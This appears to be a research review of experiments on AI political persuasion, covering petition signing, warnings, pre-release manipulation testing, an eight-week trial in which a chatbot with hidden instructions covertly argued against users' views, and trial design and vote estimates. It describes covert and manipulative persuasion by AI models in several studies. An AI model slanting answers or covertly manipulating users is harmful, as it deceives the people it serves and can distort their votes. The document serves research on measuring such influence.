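A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate site. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in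 the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The information prompt was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

The researchers conclude that effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But with so few conditions, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The reversal for the information prompt is better evidence that the two outcomes differ.

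Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A model can therefore get people to act without changing their minds. In an election, this would mean raising turnout on one side, which a benchmark that measures only opinions would not detect.

Signing a petition is much easier than voting, and people could sign minutes after the model prompted them to. An AI Overview about rent control normally doesn't prompt readers to do anything, so these figures don't measure how many readers would vote differently.

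### Warnings and perceived bias

People resist more when they know that a model is trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning that models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48.1%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

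The 48.1% is an average of the percentage reductions for each topic. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning reduced this by an average of 2.1 points. That is only a quarter, although the 8.4 estimate is very imprecise. The warning clearly helped, but "about half" may overstate its effect on the topics where the model was most persuasive.

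In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether a warning about partisan bias makes ChatGPT less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. ChatGPT tried to change their minds while remaining truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it.

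In the conversations, people who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more without being noticeably more dismissive, which may explain this result. Readers can't argue with a search answer unless they ask a follow-up question, so a warning on a results page might work differently.

This experiment also shows a drawback of warnings, since ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus. A warning that makes people resist a slanted answer may make them resist an accurate one too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but they didn't test whether warned participants could still learn from a fair answer.

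Training may also help protect people from persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned how language models work by playing the part of one had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would.

### What laboratories test before release

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account among the laboratories covered here. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and says it bases its tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on experiments with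 people.

In the method Akbulut and colleagues describe, people discuss a question of public policy, finance or health with the model for at least five turns. In one condition, the model has a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it has the same goal but no instructions to manipulate, and it must not deceive. Afterwards, participants can commit to an action or put money behind their choice, so the test measures behaviour as well as belief.

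The control group reads information cards that favour the same kind of one-sided conclusion. The results therefore show how much a model changes opinion beyond the effect of slanted static text, whereas most benchmarks compare the model with no information on the subject. The same model would probably score lower on this test than on one whose control group watches an unrelated video.

Even in the condition without manipulative techniques, the model is instructed to persuade, so the results don't show what Gemini does when a user simply asks about a policy.

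xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside biological, chemical and cyber risks. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have referred to manipulation or related ideas in their model documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both Hackenburg studies.

A threshold for severe harm is a sensible way to decide whether a model is safe to release, but it can miss small influences on many people. A model could fall well below Google DeepMind's threshold and still give millions of voters answers that lean slightly towards one side of a referendum.

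### From instructed persuasion to search answers

Instructions change how a model writes. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations based on questions from Reddit, with and without an instruction to be persuasive. An AI grader looked for 40 persuasive techniques in the models' replies.

Without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The list of techniques includes logical appeals, which appeared in 69% of replies, so almost any answer that gives a reason would count. The differences between the conditions are more informative. With the instruction, framing became more common by 18 percentage points, while replies that encouraged users to reflect fell by about the same amount, to 3.7%. The default replies therefore left users more room to make up their own minds, although the researchers didn't measure anyone's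 opinion.

Benchmark scores probably overestimate the effect of ordinary answers, both for this reason and because the benchmark conversations are long. The scores also apply only if a persuasive conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, covert persuasion during everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of a single overt conversation.

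But the scores aren't a strict upper limit. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which the warning studies suggest makes people more resistant. Someone who asks Google what a ballot measure would do has no such warning and may take the answer as neutral. A slanted answer could therefore persuade more per sentence than an open attempt to persuade, though none of these studies tested this directly.

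### A benchmark for default answers

A benchmark for answer engines should put real voters' questions to the consumer product, without any instruction to persuade, and collect several answers to each. DeliberationBench comes closest among existing benchmarks because its models were not assigned a side to argue, but it tests discussions instead of search answers.

The scoring also has to change, because benchmarks that instruct a model to persuade count movement towards the side the model was arguing for, and a default answer has no such side. If researchers counted movement in either direction, random changes of mind would look like influence. They should instead choose one direction in advance, such as towards supporting rent control, and count movement the other way as negative.

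Readers of the default answer should be compared with people who see ranked results for the same query and with people who see nothing on the subject. Two more groups could read answers that the same model wrote with instructions to argue for and against the measure. These give the model's range, and the position of the default answer within it is

(default − against) / (for − against)

The default answer works like an argument against the measure if the result is near 0, and like an argument for it if the result is near 1. Shu and colleagues found that average opinion after reading historical summaries was 3.36 for the conservative framing, 3.57 for GPT-4o's default summary and 3.67 for the liberal framing. The default summary's position is therefore (3.57 − 3.36) / (3.67 − 3.36), or about two-thirds of the way from the conservative framing to the liberal one. Wikipedia's summary was about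 one-third of the way. These positions are imprecise because the differences are small, and the midpoint isn't necessarily neutral, since a model may write more persuasively for one side.

Such a benchmark also needs many participants when effects are small. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, the size of the overt conversation's effect in the eight-week study, it needs about 120 people in each group. For an effect of 0.14 SD, the estimate for GPT-4o's default summaries, it needs about 800 per group, so a benchmark with five groups would need about 4,000 people for a single question.

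### Can simulated readers replace people?

Using AI models as readers would remove most of that cost, but current models aren't accurate enough. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their view again. Six models predicted each person's final view from their starting opinion, demographic details and personality.

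On average, five of the six models showed no significant bias. But their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale, and the sixth model, Llama 3.3, was off by 0.90. The simulated readers changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts, and most of the models predicted too many neutral views. When the models had to invent the starting opinions, all six failed, even with the demographic and personality details, so researchers would still have to survey real people first.

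The models' average predictions were also off by 0.01 to 0.12 points, so the errors for individuals did not fully cancel out across the sample. GPT-4o's default summaries shifted readers by 0.10 points on a different five-point scale, so the error could be as large as the effect a benchmark is meant to detect. Pohl and colleagues also found that some errors on separate topics cancelled out in the overall average, so a test on a single topic, such as rent control, could be further off.

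Simulated readers can't reliably pick out the answers most worth testing on people, either. The models failed to predict which comments the participants would find convincing.

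## Running a trial that reflects everyday use

A chatbot that covertly argued for one side of a policy shifted users' opinions over eight weeks about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did. The policy rarely came up, and the chatbot wrote little about it when it did. People who ask an answer engine about a ballot measure have already raised the subject, so this result probably understates the effect of a slanted answer on them. But it shows how rarely people encounter political persuasion in everyday use, and how large a trial must be to detect its effect.

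### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot with web search and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used, and they had four weeks to get used to the new one. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

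In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these groups (632 people) had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday conversations touch on it.

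| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SD effect (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

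The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they used a one-sided test, which detects movement only in the expected direction, but the 95% interval reaches zero. Seven weekly surveys showed no significant effect and no sign of growth.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics of conversation. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic.

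The small effect is only partly explained by how rarely the arguments came up. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those people, which is only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about taxes is presumably much less persuasive than several messages on the subject, and it may have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had discussed a suitable topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 SD, although the researchers chose to look at this subgroup only after seeing the results.

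They also report that people who gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the most openings, and found no detectable difference in effect between the top third, who heard 1.87 arguments on average, and the bottom third, who heard 0.78. The covert group as a whole heard about 1.2 arguments each and moved by 0.034 SD, or about 0.028 SD per argument. If every argument had that effect, the top third would have moved only 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The trial was too small to detect such a difference, so it can't show whether hearing more arguments matters.

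### How far the result applies to search

A pilot from the same project resembles search more closely than the main experiment does. In July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two versions of the chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health. When web search was on, the researchers also instructed it to search for evidence of benefits and cite sources that supported them. The other version searched for evidence on both sides and gave a balanced account.

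The slanted version shifted opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. This is five times the 0.034 SD effect of the covert arguments about basic income, and not far below the 0.25 SD that Xu, Dash and colleagues found with slanted health summaries. In the two studies with larger effects, everyone received material on the subject. The pilot wasn't preregistered and the discussion was a paid task, but 0.17 to 0.25 SD is a more reasonable starting estimate than 0.034 SD for readers of a slanted answer.

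Political conversations are also rare on answer engines, but they can still reach a sizeable minority of users before an election. Only 0.74% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, which amounts to about one for every two participants over eight weeks. If these conversations had been spread at random, 38% of participants would have had at least one. The real share is probably lower, because a few people have many political conversations and because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

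Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. This may be true for national candidates, but Anthropic found that users more often want voting help with judicial races and ballot measures, which even engaged voters may know little about. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans mostly ask Claude for political information rather than recommendations, and ask more often near elections. Slanted answers would therefore tend to reach people shortly before they vote.

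The experiment also suggests that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (each by 0.11 to 0.12 SD), although they sent about as many messages. This might deter a company from slanting its chatbot on purpose, but it is less likely to prevent a slant that comes from retrieval, which the company may not know about. Users may also be less likely to notice a one-sided answer to a question they asked than an unprompted remark about basic income.

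### Repeated exposure in the laboratory

Epstein, Newland and Tang found much larger effects from repeated exposure in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025). They showed undecided American voters three rounds of slanted content and asked for their voting preference after each round.

The first experiment used the mock search engine Kadoodle before the 2016 presidential election, with Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as the candidates. In the second, participants read simulated posts on X about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the Australian candidates from the earlier voice experiment. Two of the 14 posts in each round were news alerts that attacked one candidate. In each round of the third, a simulated voice assistant gave two slanted answers about the same candidates.

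| After round 1, 2 and 3 | VMP | Percentage points, if the candidates started level | SD effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, familiar candidates | 14%, 20%, 23% | 7, 10, 11 | 0.14, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Posts on X, unfamiliar candidates | 50%, 62%, 69% | 25, 31, 35 | 0.68, 0.86, 0.98 |
| Voice assistant, unfamiliar candidates | 72%, 91%, 99% | 36, 46, 49 | 0.80, 1.08, 1.22 |

These effects accumulate, but each round adds less than the one before. Three rounds of search produced about one and a half times the effect of one, and the third round added almost nothing on the preference scale. Epstein's group calls the effects additive, both here and in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, but if they were additive in the ordinary sense, three rounds would have tripled the effect. In the voice experiment, nearly everyone had already moved to the favoured candidate, so there was little room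 for further change.

The design also can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of quantity. Each round brought new material, so people's opinions might have shifted just as much if they had read it all at once. A group that received all three rounds of material in a single round would have tested this. Because participants answered the same questions four times in one sitting, some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

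The search experiment is the most relevant to a real election because participants knew the candidates well. Repetition also had the least effect in that experiment. Its three searches took about 19 minutes in total, and the researchers acknowledge that none of the experiments shows how long the shifts last.

### How long opinions stay changed

Persuasion by chatbots fades quickly at first, but some of it can last for months. In the pilot on social media, the effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and to between 0.06 and 0.08 over the next five weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. This roughly matches the earlier benchmark from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

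*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up. It compared AI models with champion debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people. A median of ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the people who had heard the arguments gave their opinions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment on donations to charity, neither effect was still detectable after four and a half months.

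Some effects fade much sooner. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a five-minute chat that made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans. Most of the gain was gone a week later.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after their experiment but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. This was a missed opportunity, because the survey would have shown how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained in the same sample.

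How long an answer's effect lasts matters less if people ask just before they vote, because the effect then only has to last a few minutes. The Free Systems analysis quotes a New York Times report about voters who photograph their ballots and ask chatbots to help fill them out.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The interval between exposures could explain much of the difference between the laboratory and the field. Suppose each slanted answer shifts opinion by an amount e, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next answer. After many answers, the total shift approaches

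e / (1 − r)

If 40% of a shift in opinion remains after a month and the shift fades at a steady rate, about 81% remains after a week. The cumulative effect of seeing one slanted answer a month would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.40), or 1.7 times the effect of a single answer, and that of seeing one a week at 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times. The weekly figure is probably too high, because the laboratory experiments suggest that later exposures add less than the first.

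In a single sitting, shifts in opinion barely fade between rounds, so they accumulate until opinions can hardly move further. In the field experiment, people heard roughly one short argument in eight weeks, so little could accumulate. The arguments also went against people's existing views, while Epstein's group recruited undecided voters and mostly used candidates they didn't know. The results are therefore compatible. Repeated slanted answers can have a cumulative effect, but only if people receive them often enough.

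Researchers could test this by varying the interval between answers while holding the content fixed. One group would read six slanted answers on rent control in one sitting, another would read one a week for six weeks, and two more groups would read balanced answers on the same schedules. Everyone would give their opinion immediately after the last answer and again a month later. If opinions shifted about as much in the weekly group as in the single-sitting group, the effects of ordinary searches could add up over a campaign.

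### Deciding what to assign

A researcher can randomly assign people a fixed answer, a system that writes slanted answers, or access to a feature such as AI Overviews. A fixed answer gives the most control over content. A slanted system is more realistic because people can ask it their own questions, as in *AI-Supported Information Seeking*. Assigning access shows how the feature affects opinion in practice, but not which part of its text causes the effect.

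Randomly assigning people to a conversational system doesn't identify the effect of what they read, because their own traits shape the conversation and may also affect their political opinions. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the chatbot down and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates.

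In symbols, let Z be the assigned chatbot, U the person's traits, C the conversation and Y the opinion afterwards. The researcher randomizes Z, so Z is independent of U. But C depends on both Z and U. The difference

E[Y | Z = slanted] − E[Y | Z = balanced]

is therefore a causal effect, while a comparison between people who had different kinds of conversation may not be.

In a hypothetical trial, a chatbot argues for rent control. Curious users ask follow-up questions, hear eight arguments and move 6 points, while impatient users hear two arguments and move 2 points. The six extra arguments may not explain the 4-point difference, because curious people may be readier to change their minds and might have moved 6 points after two arguments. To measure the effect of the extra arguments, the researcher has to randomize how many each user hears.

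Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuades by providing a lot of information. They limited one version of the AI to the speed and message length of human debaters, which reduced the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. The limit caused the drop in persuasion, but the result only suggests that having fewer claims was the reason, because the limited AI also wrote shorter messages and took a minute and a half to reply.

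Using fixed answers avoids differences between conversations, but the answers themselves can still differ in several ways at once. If the slanted answer is also longer and more confident than the balanced one, researchers can't tell which difference mattered. They can instead write several pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, such as whether a particular argument appears, and randomly assign which answer from each pair a participant sees. If participants can ask follow-up questions, researchers should record their opinions before and after the follow-up.

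A similar caution applies to the estimate of 0.07 SD for people the covert arguments reached. Dividing by 0.51 assumes that the hidden instructions influenced people only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If other mentions of basic income also had an effect, the estimate is too high. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to argue that side.

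### Comparison groups and outcomes

The comparison group should see whatever the answer replaces. For AI Overviews, this is the same results page without the overview. The browser extension that Agarwal and Sen used can already hide overviews in real searches. Their experiment would have measured influence on opinion if they had also surveyed people about the subjects they searched for. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a search engine or an official document, such as the voter guide that Ash and colleagues used.

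The trial also needs a balanced answer to isolate the effect of slant. The pilot on social media included one, but nobody in it used an unmodified chatbot, so it can't show whether the balanced answer also changed opinions.

Long trials also risk contamination, because people in the comparison group can use other AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the main threats to such trials, along with model updates partway through, and recommends keeping the same model version throughout. Researchers who test a commercial product can't do that, but they can run all groups at the same time, as in an audit, and save the answers people receive.

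Since knowledge, attitude and vote choice can change separately, researchers should name one of them in advance as the main outcome. Macdonald (2026), for example, reports that a Canadian chatbot improved voters' understanding of the parties' positions but had little effect on party preference or voting intention. The trial should wait until the very end to ask whether participants noticed a slant, because asking earlier would put them on guard.

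### Timing, consent and debriefing

Participants should ask their questions when they normally would, which for many means the last weeks before an election. The trial needs a survey before the first answer, one soon after it, and one when participants vote. Another survey a month later would show whether any change in opinion lasts.

A study of user memory has to run for more than one session so that the system has earlier conversations to draw on. *Tailored to you* (2026) offers a possible design. Its 992 participants asked language models for advice every day for five days, and the researchers compared models that drew on earlier conversations or a survey with one that used neither. A trial of political search could give two groups the same answer engine, with memory switched on for one group and off for the other.

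Surveys can draw attention to the subject they measure. Participants in the basic income experiment answered a question about it every week, which may have led some to think about the policy more or stick to their earlier answers. Placing the question among others on unrelated policies, as the researchers did, makes it less conspicuous. Surveying part of the sample only at the beginning and end would show whether asking every week affected the answers.

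Consent is difficult because full disclosure changes the result. Warnings make people more resistant to persuasion, so participants who know an answer is slanted no longer resemble ordinary users. The consent form for the basic income experiment said that participants might encounter persuasive information, but not on what subject or from which side. This is a reasonable compromise for a policy that few people feel strongly about. It would be harder to justify for a close referendum, where the trial could change how people vote.

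Researchers can reduce the risk by assigning equal numbers of people to answers that favour each side. The effects on the result should then roughly cancel out, though individual voters may still be misled. Researchers can also study slants that already exist by showing some people the engine's usual answer and others a balanced one, so that nobody receives a worse answer than usual. They should also plan for sensitive conversations. In the social media pilot, the chatbot had instructions to stop arguing for its side if a user showed any sign of distress.

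Debriefing should tell people how the answer was slanted and give them the missing arguments. There is some evidence that this can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed its effect. Saying only that an answer was biased may do less, since warnings in Epstein's experiments only weakened the effect of a biased ranking.

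Researchers who slant answers on purpose should debrief participants before they vote. The debriefing should undo the effect, so the trial can't measure how many votes a slanted answer changes. It should instead measure voting intentions before the debriefing. Studies of the engine's normal answers can measure actual votes.

### How many people a trial needs

With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations takes

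n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the sample. If opinions before and after have a correlation of r, measuring them beforehand reduces the required number to (1 − r²) times the original, or 36% of it when r is 0.8.

| Effect | Example | People per group | With a prior measure (r = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 SD | One overt conversation | 120 | 44 |
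| 0.25 SD | Slanted health summary | 250 | 90 |
| 0.17 SD | Slanted chatbot on social media | 540 | 200 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 | 4,900 |

The basic income experiment was smaller than the last row of the table requires, even though six earlier measures of opinion made its estimate about twice as precise. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical trial would have about a 60% chance of finding it with the same one-sided test, and just under 50% with a two-sided test. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise all the numbers in the table by about 70%.

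Participants who never ask about the subject dilute the measured effect. Suppose a slanted answer shifts its readers' opinions by 0.25 SD, but only 13% of participants ask a question that produces one. The average effect on everyone assigned is 0.13 × 0.25, or about 0.033 SD. Detecting an effect that small takes about 14,900 people per group, almost 60 times as many as if everyone had read the answer.

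The solution is to randomize people when they search. A browser extension could wait for a search about rent control, then randomly show either the usual overview or none. The trial would survey only people who made such a search. The comparison is fair because people search before the extension assigns them to a group. The trial needs about 500 of these people. If 13% of participants make such a search, it must recruit roughly 3,850 participants, instead of the 29,700 that the diluted design requires. If 19% drop out before the final survey, as in the basic income experiment, it must recruit about 4,750.

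### From an effect to a number of votes

A trial's result can be turned into a rough number of votes. Suppose there are 10 million voters and 13% of them ask a chatbot about the referendum, the share of eligible British voters who used chatbots for election information in 2024, according to Luettgau and colleagues. Half the answers are slanted towards yes and the rest are balanced. If a slanted answer moves 2% of its readers from no to yes, the number of changed votes is

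10,000,000 × 0.13 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 13,000

If it moves 20%, the number is 130,000. The lower figure is close to the covert chatbot's estimated effect on the people it reached, and the higher one is close to the effect of the overt conversation. The margin changes by twice as much, 0.26 percentage points in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

The effect may also fade before the vote. If people ask a month in advance and 40% of the shift remains, the totals fall to about 5,000 and 52,000.

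The last number in the formula has to be the effect on people who read a slanted answer. The basic income experiment's main estimate, a shift of 1 percentage point, is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% who never encountered the topic. Multiplying that average by the share who did encounter it would adjust for the other 40% twice.

The right use of that estimate is to multiply it by the number of people who use the chatbot for any purpose. In the British survey, the 13% of voters who sought election information were 32% of chatbot users, so about 41% of voters used chatbots. If a company had covertly promoted one side to all of them, the estimate would be

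10,000,000 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 41,000

votes. This is probably too high, because participants were paid to use the chatbot regularly and it always argued against their existing view. A company promoting one side would also reach many people who already agreed with it. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the margin of error runs from about 66,000 votes in the wrong direction to 152,000 in the intended one.
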